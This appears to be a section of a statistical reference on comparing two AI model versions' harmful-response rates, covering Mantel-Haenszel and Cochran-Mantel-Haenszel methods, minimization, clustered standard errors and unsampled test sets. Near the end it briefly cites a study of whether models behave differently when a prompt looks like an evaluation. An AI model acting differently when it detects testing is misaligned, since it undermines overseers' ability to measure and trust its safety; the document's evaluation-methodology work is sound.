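If a cell has 20 prompts, ten per version, and neither version fails on any of them, the cell-weighted estimator gives a difference of zero. It also gives an uncertainty of zero, because its variance formula uses $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. But ten prompts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. If all of a cell's prompts go to one version, the cell has no estimate. Minimization leaves the split inside a small cell close to a series of coin tosses, so a cell of four prompts goes entirely to one version about one time in eight.

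Variance estimates of zero matter less when there are many cells, because estimates that are too high in other cells tend to offset them. With a failure rate of 1%, the true variance of a verdict is 0.0099. A cell of ten prompts has no failures 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. It has exactly one failure 9% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.1, ten times too high. The estimate is right on average if the evaluator divides by one less than the number of prompts. *Inference under covariate-adaptive randomization with many strata* (Xin, Liu and Ma, 2024) recommends a standard error with this kind of correction. In one of its simulations, minimization assigned 500 units in 25 cells. The true chance error was 0.72, and the average standard error was 0.70 without the correction and 0.72 with it.

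This averaging needs enough failures in the evaluation as a whole. Ye and colleagues advise a minimum of ten units per version in every cell, but that doesn't guarantee enough failures. An evaluation with 12 cells of 20 prompts, split equally between the versions, meets this minimum. At a failure rate of 1%, it would produce 2.4 failures on average, and none at all in 9% of runs. In those runs, the 95% interval would run from 0 to 0, although the true standard error is 1.28 percentage points. At the same failure rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a cell requires 299 prompts per version, or more than 7,000 prompts for 12 cells and two versions.

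### The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference

An older estimator handles empty cells without any special treatment. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a method for combining several two-by-two tables in 1959, and Sander Greenland and James Robins adapted it in 1985 to differences between rates, which statisticians call risk differences:

$$\hat\Delta_{MH} = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\big[\hat p_B(s)-\hat p_A(s)\big]}{\sum_s w(s)}, \qquad w(s) = \frac{n_A(s)\,n_B(s)}{n(s)}$$

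A cell of four prompts has a weight of 1 if they split two and two, 0.75 if they split three and one, and 0 if one version received all four. When every cell splits equally, the weights are proportional to cell size and the result matches the cell-weighted estimate, but the two differ when the shares deliberately vary across cells. The regression with one term per category uses the same weights, so this estimator would also give −0.81 points instead of −0.45 in the earlier example, where B received few weapons prompts.

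The estimator can be valid even when the difference varies between cells, although textbooks usually present it as requiring the same difference in every cell. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* that it then has two possible targets. The first is the average of the cells' true differences under the weights $w(s)$, which changes from run to run because it depends on how the prompts happened to split. The second is the average difference in the population. With a few large cells, the estimator is valid for this population average without further conditions on the differences. With many small cells, the differences must not vary too much, and no single cell may account for most of the variation.

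For the first target, their robust variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{MH} = \frac{1}{\big(\sum_s w(s)\big)^2}\sum_s w(s)^2\left[\frac{\hat p_A(s)(1-\hat p_A(s))}{n_A(s)-1} + \frac{\hat p_B(s)(1-\hat p_B(s))}{n_B(s)-1}\right]$$

For the population average, the new formula adds a second term to cover the random cell sizes and splits. The older formula by Greenland and Robins divides by $n_A(s)$ and $n_B(s)$, which makes it too small when cells are small. The new formula works for a few large cells, many small ones or a mixture, as long as very few cells have only one unit in either version.

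Qiu and colleagues tested the new 95% intervals in simulations with 500 units and a 2:1 split. For the first target, the intervals contained the true value in 93.6% to 96.1% of runs across nine settings. For the population average, the old and new formulas differed most in coverage when there were 30 small cells and the differences varied strongly. The older formula's intervals then contained the true value in 89.7% of runs, compared with 94.8% for the new one. In a cancer trial with 156 patients at 21 institutions, the older standard error was 6.3 points and the new one 7.7. But event rates in the simulations were 10% or more, and the proofs assume rates that stay away from 0 and 1. The article does not address rare outcomes, so its coverage figures may not hold at a failure rate of 1%.

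### The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

The matching test uses the same numerator but estimates the variance from both versions together:

$$z = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\big[\hat p_B(s)-\hat p_A(s)\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_s w(s)\,\bar p(s)\,(1-\bar p(s))\,\dfrac{n(s)}{n(s)-1}}}$$

Here $\bar p(s)$ is the share of the cell's prompts that failed, across both versions. A version with no failures in a cell therefore no longer has a variance of zero, as long as the other version has some. Cells without any failures still contribute nothing, but this is correct because there were no failures to distribute by chance between the versions.

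The original purpose of the test is to check the *strong null*, the hypothesis that the version changes no unit's outcome. Under this hypothesis, every failure would have happened with either version, and only chance decides how many are assigned to B. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number. An evaluator usually cares more about the *weak null*, the hypothesis that the average difference is zero, even if B is worse in some cells and better in others.

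Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, proved that with an equal split the test is also correct for the weak null in large samples. The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let $\delta(s)$ be the difference in a cell and $v_A(s)$ and $v_B(s)$ the variances of a single verdict. With an equal split,

$$4\,\bar p(s)(1-\bar p(s)) = 2\,\big[v_A(s)+v_B(s)\big] + \delta(s)^2$$

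The first part on the right averages to $\sigma_U^2$ over the cells, which is the noise within cells. Under the weak null, the average of $\delta(s)^2$ is exactly $\sigma_V^2$, the noise from random cell sizes. Pooling the versions therefore adds the right amount of variance without a separate estimate.

Qiu and colleagues had concluded that the test does not control false positives for the weak null. They compared its denominator with $\sigma_U^2$ alone, which is correct for their first target, but the population average also requires $\sigma_V^2$. Glimm's result resolves this objection for equal splits, but with unequal splits the test can still be too lenient or too strict. In an extreme example of Glimm's, the event rate is 30% for one treatment and either 55% or 5% for the other. At a nominal 5%, the false-positive rate is about 2.5% when the second treatment gets a tenth of the units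 and 8.7% when it gets nine tenths.

This problem nearly disappears when failures are rare, because the variance of a verdict is then almost equal to the failure rate. Versions with the same average failure rate therefore have nearly the same average variance. Suppose version A fails on 7% of prompts in each of two equally common categories, while version B fails on 12% in one and 2% in the other. Glimm's formula then gives a false-positive rate of 4.7% if B gets 20% of the prompts and 5.3% if it gets 80%.

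Tests that estimate each version's variance separately have more trouble. Glimm compared such a test, known as a Wald test, with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test in 100,000 simulated trials per setting. These are the one-sided false-positive rates under the weak null, where the nominal level is 2.5%:

| Cells | Units | Split | Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1:1 | 2.46% | 2.93% |
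| 4 | 100 | 2:1 | 2.30% | 3.63% |
| 8 | 100 | 1:1 | 2.48% | 3.19% |
| 8 | 100 | 2:1 | 2.41% | 4.03% |
| 8 | 200 | 1:1 | 2.45% | 2.79% |
| 8 | 200 | 2:1 | 2.46% | 3.29% |

Glimm also gave the Wald test a stricter threshold to remove its excess false positives. With an equal split, the two tests' rates of detecting true differences then differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

The event rates in these simulations were mostly between 15% and 50%, and an unequal split can cause worse errors when failures are rare. Suppose both versions fail on 1% of prompts, A gets 1,600 prompts and has its expected 16 failures, and B gets 400. With separate variances and no cells, B comes out significantly safer whenever it has 0 or 1 failures instead of the expected 4, which happens 9% of the time. It comes out significantly worse only when it has 11 or more, which happens 0.3% of the time. The imbalance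 arises because a low count for B both makes B look safe and shrinks the standard error. With a pooled variance, each of these false alarms occurs about 2% of the time. When a new version gets a small share of traffic, the separate-variance test is therefore more likely to make the more dangerous error of showing the new version to be safer when it isn't.

*Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods in trials of 30 to 150 patients, with four cells, simple randomization and an event rate of 20%. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test stayed close to 5% false positives at every size. Wald tests based on the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference gave too many false positives in trials of up to about 120 patients, even with the robust variance. An exact test that did not adjust for the cells never exceeded 5%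 but had the least power. A trial of 120 patients has 24 events on average. If reliability depends on the number of events, matching it at a failure rate of 1% would take about 2,400 prompts. This conversion is rough because Schnuerch and colleagues leave rates near zero to future work.

Even with pooling, the normal approximation is unreliable when there are only a handful of failures. If the split is equal and no cell has more than one failure, $z$ is B's failures minus A's, divided by the square root of the total number of failures. With four failures, a 4 to 0 result gives $z = 2$ and counts as significant, but two equally safe versions would produce a 4 to 0 result, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The false-positive rate is 7.0% with eight failures, 2.1% with ten and 3.5% with fifteen.

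The exact version of the test replaces the normal curve with the true probabilities of each way in which the failures could have fallen within the cells. Its false-positive rate cannot exceed the nominal level. The price is power, since with five failures or fewer in this layout no result can reach 5% in a two-sided test. (Re-running the assignment rule is another way to get exact p-values.)

### What carries over to minimization

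Unlike Glimm, minimization does not fix the split in every cell, but the test and its exact version remain valid for the strong null, with equal or unequal shares. As in the proof for the cell-weighted estimator, the labels and assignments can be treated as fixed. B's count then has the probabilities that the test assumes, however uneven the split.

For the weak null, the result carries over if the target split is equal and the cells are large. The weight of a cell is then $n(s)/4 - D(s)^2/n(s)$. In the earlier cell with 244 prompts for A and 256 for B, this is 124.93 instead of 125, so both Mantel-Haenszel methods use practically the same weights as the cell-weighted estimator. The theorem of Ye and colleagues supplies the distribution of that estimator after minimization, and Glimm's algebra shows that the denominator matches it. (Neither article states this combined result.)

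The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues conditions on the number of prompts that each version received in each cell. Its proof requires only that assignment within cells not depend on difficulty, which is true of minimization. Their second theorem, for the population average, assumes that each unit is assigned independently of the others. With an 80:20 split, the weights vary directly with imbalances, and the extra variance depends on how minimization makes those imbalances depend on one another. The cell-weighted estimator is the better choice for such a split.

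The evidence is weaker for many small cells. Xin and colleagues proved that the cell-weighted estimator still works when the number of cells grows along with the evaluation, but only if each version's share converges in all cells at once. They verified this condition for blocks and simple randomization, but only conjecture that it holds for minimization. Their simulations support the conjecture, with coverage of 94% to 96% after minimization in 25 to 100 cells. However, those cells held 20 to 40 units on average, and the outcomes were continuous measurements rather than rare failures.

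### How finely to cut the categories

Fine categories reduce precision when minimization leaves the cells uneven. If the failure rate is the same everywhere and the prompts in each cell are split as if by fair coin tosses, a cell with $n(s)$ prompts has an average weight of $(n(s)-1)/4$. The Mantel-Haenszel estimator then has about the same variance as it would with exact splits and one fewer prompt per cell. With 2,000 prompts in 120 cells, this is like losing 120 prompts, or 6% of the sample.

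When failures are rare, the gain from fine categories is usually smaller than that. If both versions fail on 0.2% of one half of the prompts and 1.8% of the other, accounting for this ninefold difference reduces the variance by less than 1%.

Bands can still be useful in the assignment because they capture patterns that a straight line misses. Zhao and Hu give the example of cholesterol, where both very low and very high values are bad signs, and the same could be true of prompt length. They also warn that model-free inference "collapses quickly" when the number of cells is large relative to the sample size.

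One of their simulations suggests that an evaluator can assign prompts by fine categories and analyse the results by coarser ones. They repeatedly resampled 400 patients from a diabetes trial, divided into 12 cells. When the assignment balanced every cell, the test detected the treatment effect 87.2% of the time with all the cells in the analysis and 86.3% with only a few of them. After simple randomization, leaving out the same cells reduced the detection rate from 87.2% to 65.8%. The assignment rule was related to minimization but also balanced the individual cells, so the coarse analysis might detect the effect less often after ordinary minimization. The outcome was also much easier to predict than a rare failure is.

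Merging small cells is the usual remedy, although Ye and colleagues list it as a subject for future research. The evaluator should write down the merging rule before the run, such as combining all non-English languages into one cell within each harm category. The rule can depend on cell sizes and the failure rates of earlier versions, but not on the new verdicts.

A merged cell contains prompts of different difficulty, and minimization may have divided the harder ones unevenly between the two versions. If each version gets half the prompts overall, this does little harm, for the same reason that the ordinary test remains usable. If the allocation is unequal, some bias from the shift problem can return, but it matters only in very large evaluations, where most cells are big enough that they don't need merging.

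According to Xin and colleagues, the evaluator can either drop the cells that lack an estimate, which changes the population the comparison describes, or fill each gap with the same version's failure rate in a group of similar cells.

### Fifteen failures in twelve cells

Suppose minimization has divided 1,000 prompts from four harm categories and three languages. Each version has 500 prompts, and every category and language splits evenly:

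| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harassment** | A 1 of 152, B 2 of 148 | A 0 of 37, B 1 of 43 | A 0 of 11, B 0 of 9 |
| **Self-harm** | A 1 of 97, B 2 of 103 | A 1 of 33, B 1 of 27 | A 0 of 5, B 1 of 5 |
| **Fraud** | A 0 of 98, B 1 of 102 | A 0 of 21, B 0 of 19 | A 0 of 4, B 0 of 2 |
| **Weapons** | A 0 of 33, B 2 of 27 | A 0 of 9, B 1 of 11 | A 0 of 0, B 1 of 4 |

Version A failed 3 times and version B failed 12 times. Five cells have fewer than ten prompts for at least one version, and A received no Swahili weapons prompts. The one-sided p-values below give the chance of a result at least this unfavourable to B if the versions are equally safe.

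| Method | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, ordinary test | 1.80 | 0.30 to 3.30 | 0.009 |
| Cell-weighted estimator, without the empty cell | 1.65 | 0.19 to 3.10 | 0.013 |
| Mantel-Haenszel risk difference, robust variance | 1.64 | 0.17 to 3.11 | 0.014 |
| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, normal approximation | | | 0.014 |
| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, exact | | | 0.025 |

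The raw difference is larger because it includes B's failure on a Swahili weapons prompt. The other methods exclude that failure because A has no results on Swahili weapons prompts to compare it with. If we replace A's missing failure rate with its rate on the other weapons prompts, which is zero, the cell-weighted estimate rises to 1.74.

The three standard errors are all between 0.74 and 0.77 points, so the choice of variance formula hardly matters here. The normal approximation matters more. The exact p-value is 0.0253, nearly twice the approximate one and just above the 2.5% threshold, while all the other methods give p-values below it.

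Merging Hindi and Swahili within each category leaves eight nonempty cells. The Mantel-Haenszel difference becomes 1.78 points, with an interval from 0.29 to 3.26, and the exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.018. After minimization this p-value is no longer strictly exact, because the program assigned the two languages by separate rows. An evaluator who chose between 0.018 and 0.025 after seeing both could choose which side of the threshold the result fell on. The evidence is also sensitive to single failures. If the one failure on a Hindi weapons prompt had been A's instead of B's, the exact p-value in the original twelve cells would have been 0.082.

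## Related prompts, repeat users and fixed test sets

In the example with fifteen failures, B failed on four weapons prompts: two in English, one in Hindi and one in Swahili. Suppose those four prompts were paraphrases and translations of a single request. The evaluation would then have found one weakness four times. If the evaluator counts it once, B has 9 failures against A's 3, and two equally safe versions would produce a result at least this bad for B about 7% of the time. With 12 failures against 3, the figure is 2%. (Both figures ignore the cells.)

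C1 excludes this case, because it requires the units to be independent draws. Real evaluations contain many *families*, groups of related units that tend to pass or fail together. (Statisticians call them clusters.) They arise in several ways:

- Test writers fill in one template many times. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs of safe and unsafe situations for AI agents from 43 template families.
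- Test writers reword or translate a request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses clusters of near-equivalent wordings, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali.
- Evaluators sample several responses to one prompt.
- One user has many conversations, and one conversation has many turns.

### How much families add to the standard error

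Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the verdicts on two members of the same family, and $m$ the number of members. If all members of a family go to the same version, the true variance exceeds the ordinary formula by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

Suppose 400 users have ten conversations each, the within-user correlation is 0.3, and the evaluator assigns each user to one version. The design effect is 3.7, so the 4,000 conversations give as much information as about 1,080 independent ones. At a failure rate of 4%, the standard error of the difference is 1.19 percentage points, 1.9 times the 0.62 calculated by treating all the conversations as independent. An evaluator who used the smaller figure would find a significant difference between two equally safe versions 31% of the time.

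A *clustered standard error* captures this without an assumed correlation. The ordinary formula squares each verdict's deviation from the average and adds up the squares. The clustered formula first adds up the deviations within each family and then squares the totals, so a family whose members all fail together has a large effect. In 2024, Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on three capability tests:

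| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. In DROP and RACE-H, a family is all the questions about one passage of text. In MGSM, a family is one maths problem in ten languages, so MGSM is the closest of the three to a set of translated safety prompts. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. Mandujano Reyes simulated families of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios between 1.4 and 2.1.

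Comparable figures for safety prompts are scarce. In a pilot, *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents that includes safety tasks, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task. With five trials per task, this correlation would multiply the standard error by 1.7. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures on frontier models and found none that reported how results within a family depend on one another.

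Kaur describes the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, so the responses to that prompt were clearly not independent. The simplest way to handle repeated responses is to average them for each prompt first, which makes the prompt the unit of analysis. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) do this for the unsafe rate in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*.

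Outside safety, the correction ranges from small to very large. It widened the intervals by 11% to 27% in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas in which six comparisons share each context. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions per underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the whole test provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. A safety benchmark that fills a few templates with hundreds of nouns could have the same problem.

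Families also make a rare failure easier to miss. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 independent prompts produce no failures about 5% of the time. If the 300 prompts are 30 families of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the chance of no failures is about 27%, because the failures are concentrated in a few families that the evaluator may not have included. (This uses the beta-binomial distribution, which Kaur recommends for such data.)

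### Assigning the members of a family separately

The design effect assumes that whole families go to one version. Evaluators often assign the members separately, and then the correction can be much too large. To see why, write the verdict on member $i$ of family $f$ as

$$Y_{fi}(A) = \mu_A + h_f - g_f + e_{fi}(A), \qquad Y_{fi}(B) = \mu_B + h_f + g_f + e_{fi}(B)$$

$\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the versions' overall failure rates. The term $h_f$ is the family's shared difficulty, which raises or lowers both versions' failure rates. The term $g_f$ is positive if B does worse on this family, relative to A, than it does on average. The term $e_{fi}$ is the remaining variation specific to the individual member. All three terms average zero, with variances $\sigma_h^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The families are independent draws, and so are the members within a family.

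Suppose there are $F$ families of $m$ members, or $n = Fm$ units, and half the units go to each version. If whole families go to one version, each version's failure rate is an average over $F/2$ families. The variance of the difference is

$$\frac{4}{F}\left(\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}\right) = \frac{4}{n}\left(m\,\sigma_h^2 + m\,\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2\right)$$

(A correlation between $h_f$ and $g_f$ would raise the variance for one version and lower it by the same amount for the other.)

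If half of each family goes to each version, the evaluator can subtract one half from the other. The shared difficulty $h_f$ is in both halves and disappears. But $g_f$ has opposite signs in the two halves, so the subtraction leaves $2g_f$:

$$\frac{1}{F}\left(4\,\sigma_g^2 + \frac{4\,\sigma_e^2}{m}\right) = \frac{4}{n}\left(m\,\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2\right)$$

Assigning each member by coin toss splits each family only roughly in half, so some of the shared difficulty remains and the variance is $\frac{4}{n}(\sigma_h^2 + m\,\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. The naive formula gives $\frac{4}{n}(\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ in every case.

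Separate assignment therefore deals with difficulty that both versions share, but not with differences between the versions that vary by family. If B is unusually bad at one template, including that template makes B look worse however evenly the evaluator splits its prompts between the versions. The table shows the true standard error as a multiple of the naive one for 400 users with ten conversations each. In the first column, shared difficulty accounts for the whole correlation of 0.3. In the second, it accounts for 0.25, and differences between the versions that vary by user account for the other 0.05.

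| Assignment | Shared difficulty only | Some variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole users | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| A coin toss for each conversation | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Half of each user's conversations to each version | 0.84 | 1.10 |

When a coin toss assigns each conversation to a version, the naive test in the second column has a false-positive rate of about 10%. Separate assignment is nearly always the better choice for prompts, but it is riskier for users, because someone who has talked with version A may behave differently with version B.

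*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models mention by name, corrected for correlation within prompts when comparing groups of prompts, but not when comparing models. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so for comparisons between groups of prompts, the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. To compare models, the study compared answers within each prompt, which cancels out the prompt's difficulty. This is valid for those 120 prompts, but it ignores how the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt, so the result may not apply to new ones.

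*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much that variation matters. For nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, it calculated the difference in scores on each question and grouped the differences by the test's 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject this still gave a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mainly from a few subjects. The individual estimates are rough because there are only 14 groups.

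Subjects are arguably cells rather than families. Whether a group of prompts is a cell or a family depends on what a new evaluation would contain. If it would cover the same twelve harm categories, the categories are cells, and the cell-weighted estimator already allows for differences between them. If it would use newly written templates, the current templates are a sample, and the evaluator needs to treat them as families.

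Some standard software omits the variation in the difference. The regression that Mandujano Reyes recommends for clustered questions has a term for each family's difficulty but none for a difference between versions that is specific to the family. A clustered standard error for the raw difference includes it:

$$SE^2 = \sum_f \left[\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in f,\,B}(Y_i - \hat p_B) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in f,\,A}(Y_i - \hat p_A)\right]^2$$

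The inner sums run over the members of family $f$ assigned to B and to A, and $n_B$ and $n_A$ are the total numbers of units assigned to each version. The formula works for all three kinds of assignment because shared difficulty cancels inside the bracket only to the extent that the family was split between the versions.

### Running blocks and minimization on users or families

To assign whole families, the evaluator gives the program one entry per family. The program looks up the family's cell or its rows, draws a version, and assigns it to every member, including conversations the user has not started yet. Each factor must describe the whole family, as a user's language does. The harm category of a single conversation doesn't qualify, but the evaluator could use the most common category in the user's past conversations.

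The program counts families, so each version can receive 200 users while one gets far more conversations. Adding a factor for size, such as three bands of last month's usage, limits this imbalance. Assigning whole families also leaves fewer units to spread over the cells. With 400 users, 120 cells would hold about three users each, too few for blocking to help much, so the evaluator needs minimization or fewer factors.

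Splitting every family evenly is simpler. The evaluator makes each family its own cell and randomly assigns half of its members to each version, so a family of two becomes a matched pair.

### When families differ in size

When families differ in size, the average difference can depend on whether each family or each conversation counts equally. Suppose half of the users are light users with 2 conversations each and half are heavy users with 18. B's failure rate is 2 percentage points higher than A's for light users and 1 point lower for heavy users. B is then 0.5 points worse if every user counts equally, but 0.7 points better if every conversation does, because heavy users have 90% of the conversations.

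*Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) gives an estimator for each target. To count users equally, the evaluator calculates each user's failure rate, averages these rates within each version, and subtracts one average from the other. To count conversations equally, the evaluator weights each user's rate by that user's total number of conversations. The raw difference can differ from both targets if the judge sees only some of the conversations. In this example, it would centre on −0.25 points if the judge saw at most six conversations per user. Bugni and colleagues surveyed cluster experiments published in an economics journal between 2018 and 2022, and found that as many as a third used an analysis that may not estimate either target.

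They proved that when the evaluator assigns whole families by a rule such as blocks within cells, both estimators are consistent, meaning they converge on their targets as the number of families grows. The usual clustered standard error is then generally too large, for the same reason that the ordinary standard error is too large for single prompts. Their theory requires the imbalances in different cells to be independent in large samples, so it does not cover minimization.

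The theorem of Ye and colleagues can fill this gap if the family becomes the unit. C1 then requires only that families are independent draws, and the outcome is the share of the family's members that fail. The cell-weighted estimator, applied to these shares, gives a valid comparison that counts families equally. To count conversations equally, the evaluator can subtract the overall failure rate from each family's share and multiply the result by the family's size relative to the average size. (Neither article states this combination.)

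Comparing the average of the family rates within each cell, then weighting the cells by their numbers of conversations, can give an inconsistent estimate when there are many small cells (Wang and Hansen, 2024, *Design-based Hájek estimation for clustered and stratified experiments*). For example, if every cell is a pair of one light and one heavy user, each version gets the heavy user half the time, and the estimate centres on +0.5 points instead of −0.7 however many pairs there are. Wang and Hansen recommend the Hájek estimator, which calculates one overall rate for each version and then subtracts. It weights each family by its size divided by the probability of the assignment it received. With an equal split and every conversation judged, the estimate is B's total failures divided by its total conversations, minus the same ratio for A. Its bias shrinks in proportion to the number of families.

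All these results assume that a family's size is fixed before assignment. If users like version B and talk to it more, the number of conversations depends partly on which version they were assigned. A comparison that weights users equally still works, as long as every user has at least one conversation.

### The number of families sets the limit

When whole families are assigned together, the independent terms in the normal approximation are the family totals, so 4,000 conversations by 400 users give only 400 terms. Each additional conversation per user helps less, and under the design effect $F$ families are never worth more than $F/\rho$ independent units, or about 1,330 for the 400 users. The same limit applies to repeated responses. In an example from Miller, two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so even thousands of answers to each of 1,000 questions would be worth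 no more than one answer to each of 3,000 questions.

Unequal family sizes lower the limit further. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average family size to calculate the design effect as a reasonable approximation. This works when sizes are similar, but not for the light and heavy users above. They average ten conversations each, but weighting each user by their number of conversations raises the average to 16.4 and the design effect from 3.7 to 5.6.

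Confidence intervals can be unreliable when there are few families. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) reports simulations with clusters of up to 500 members. With 24 clusters, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 91% of the time, and only about 84% after adjustment for a further characteristic. With 100 clusters, the figures were about 94% and 93%. Wang and Hansen make the same point with a nutrition trial of 1,448 children, which is statistically a small study because the children attended only 20 after-school sites.

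Results from a small number of families are even harder to analyse when failures are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items with 84 responses each to test whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. For harmful responses, the large-sample test of one interaction gave a p-value of 0.025. A *cluster bootstrap*, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of whole items, gave 0.18. The paper attributes the difference to a known instability of this bootstrap with few clusters and rare events, and keeps 0.025 as its main result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. Even so, 1,680 responses to 20 items are weak evidence about a rare behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues add a useful check for template families, leaving out one family at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

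### Test sets that nobody sampled

In many benchmarks, somebody wrote the prompts or collected ones that had made an earlier model fail, so the prompts are not a random sample from any population. Treating families of related prompts as the units does not solve this, because nobody drew the families at random either.

Random assignment still supports a conclusion about these particular prompts. The target is their own average difference:

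$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)\big]$$

The potential outcomes are now fixed numbers, and only the assignment is random. For a random split within each cell, Liu and Yang (2019), in *Regression-adjusted average treatment effect estimates in stratified randomized experiments*, give the exact variance of the cell-weighted estimator:

$$\sum_s \left(\frac{n(s)}{n}\right)^2\left[\frac{S_A^2(s)}{n_A(s)} + \frac{S_B^2(s)}{n_B(s)} - \frac{S_\tau^2(s)}{n(s)}\right]$$

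Here $S_A^2(s)$ and $S_B^2(s)$ are the variances of the two potential outcomes within the cell, and $S_\tau^2(s)$ is the variance of the unit-level difference $Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$. The formula no longer includes $\sigma_V^2$, the noise from random cell sizes, because the prompts in hand are now the whole population.

The subtracted term reduces the variance further, but the evaluator cannot estimate it, because they see each prompt's outcome under only one model version. Leaving it out makes the variance estimate too large on average, and the interval too wide. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments*, proved that this error is safe for a similar design, because in large experiments the usual interval is valid if and only if its variance estimate is not too small on average.

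In the table of 1,000 prompts at the start of this reference, the verdict changes on 38. For 2,000 prompts with the same proportions, not divided into cells, the standard error is 0.88 points for the population, as before, but 0.76 for these prompts alone. An evaluator who uses 0.88 to test for a difference on these prompts alone has a false-positive rate of about 2.4% instead of 5%. The target $\Delta_n$ refers only to the responses in this run. The standard error of 0.88 is also large enough for a claim about fresh responses to the same prompts, if the responses are independent.

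Minimization fits this theory if the evaluator shuffles the prompts first. The program uses only the labels, so after a shuffle every split of a cell's prompts into two groups of the observed sizes is equally likely. Liu and Yang's formula then applies with the actual counts.

Families of related prompts matter less when the question is only how the two versions compare on this fixed test set. If the evaluator assigns the prompts in each family separately, a difference between versions that varies by family adds no noise, because the set of families is fixed, and the naive standard error is large enough. If the evaluator assigns each family as a whole to one version, the comparison still needs a standard error clustered by family, because the harder families may all have gone to the same version.

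None of this extends to future prompts. Suppose B fails 2 points less often than A on direct requests but 3 points more often on role-play, and the benchmark contains only direct requests. The estimate will be close to −2. If harmful requests in real use are half direct and half role-play, B fails 0.5 points more often than A there. Increasing the benchmark from 2,000 prompts to 200,000 reduces the margin of error from about 1.7 points to 0.17, but the estimate stays close to −2. Balancing makes A's prompts resemble B's, but both groups still differ from real use as much as the benchmark does.

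Kaur makes this argument for a single model that passes every prompt, which could still fail on nearly all real requests if they are of a kind that the benchmark almost never includes. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests language models as a defence against social engineering. It calculates its intervals by resampling 20 scenario families and warns readers not to treat the intervals as "population-level deployment guarantees".

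To support the wider claim, an evaluator needs some connection between the test prompts and future ones. If the benchmark covers every category found in real traffic, the evaluator can replace the weights $n(s)/n$ with the categories' shares of traffic. This corrects the mix of categories but assumes that the benchmark's prompts in each category are typical of it. A random sample of logged conversations avoids that assumption for the period the logs cover.

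## Changing traffic, adaptive testers and users who affect one another

Traffic can change even within a single run. A news story may bring a wave of questions about one harm category, or a new group of users may arrive with harder requests. Later prompts come from a different population than earlier ones, which breaks C1. Clinical trials have the same problem. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* describes a trial of the drug azathioprine that enrolled 248 patients with a liver disease over seven years. Patients who joined later had less bilirubin in their blood on average, which meant a better prognosis.

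### Keeping the versions balanced over time

With an equal split, this kind of *drift* doesn't bias the comparison. Under simple randomization, blocks or minimization, every prompt has a 50% chance of going to B, whatever its date. But one version can still get more of the late prompts by chance, which adds noise if late prompts are harder.

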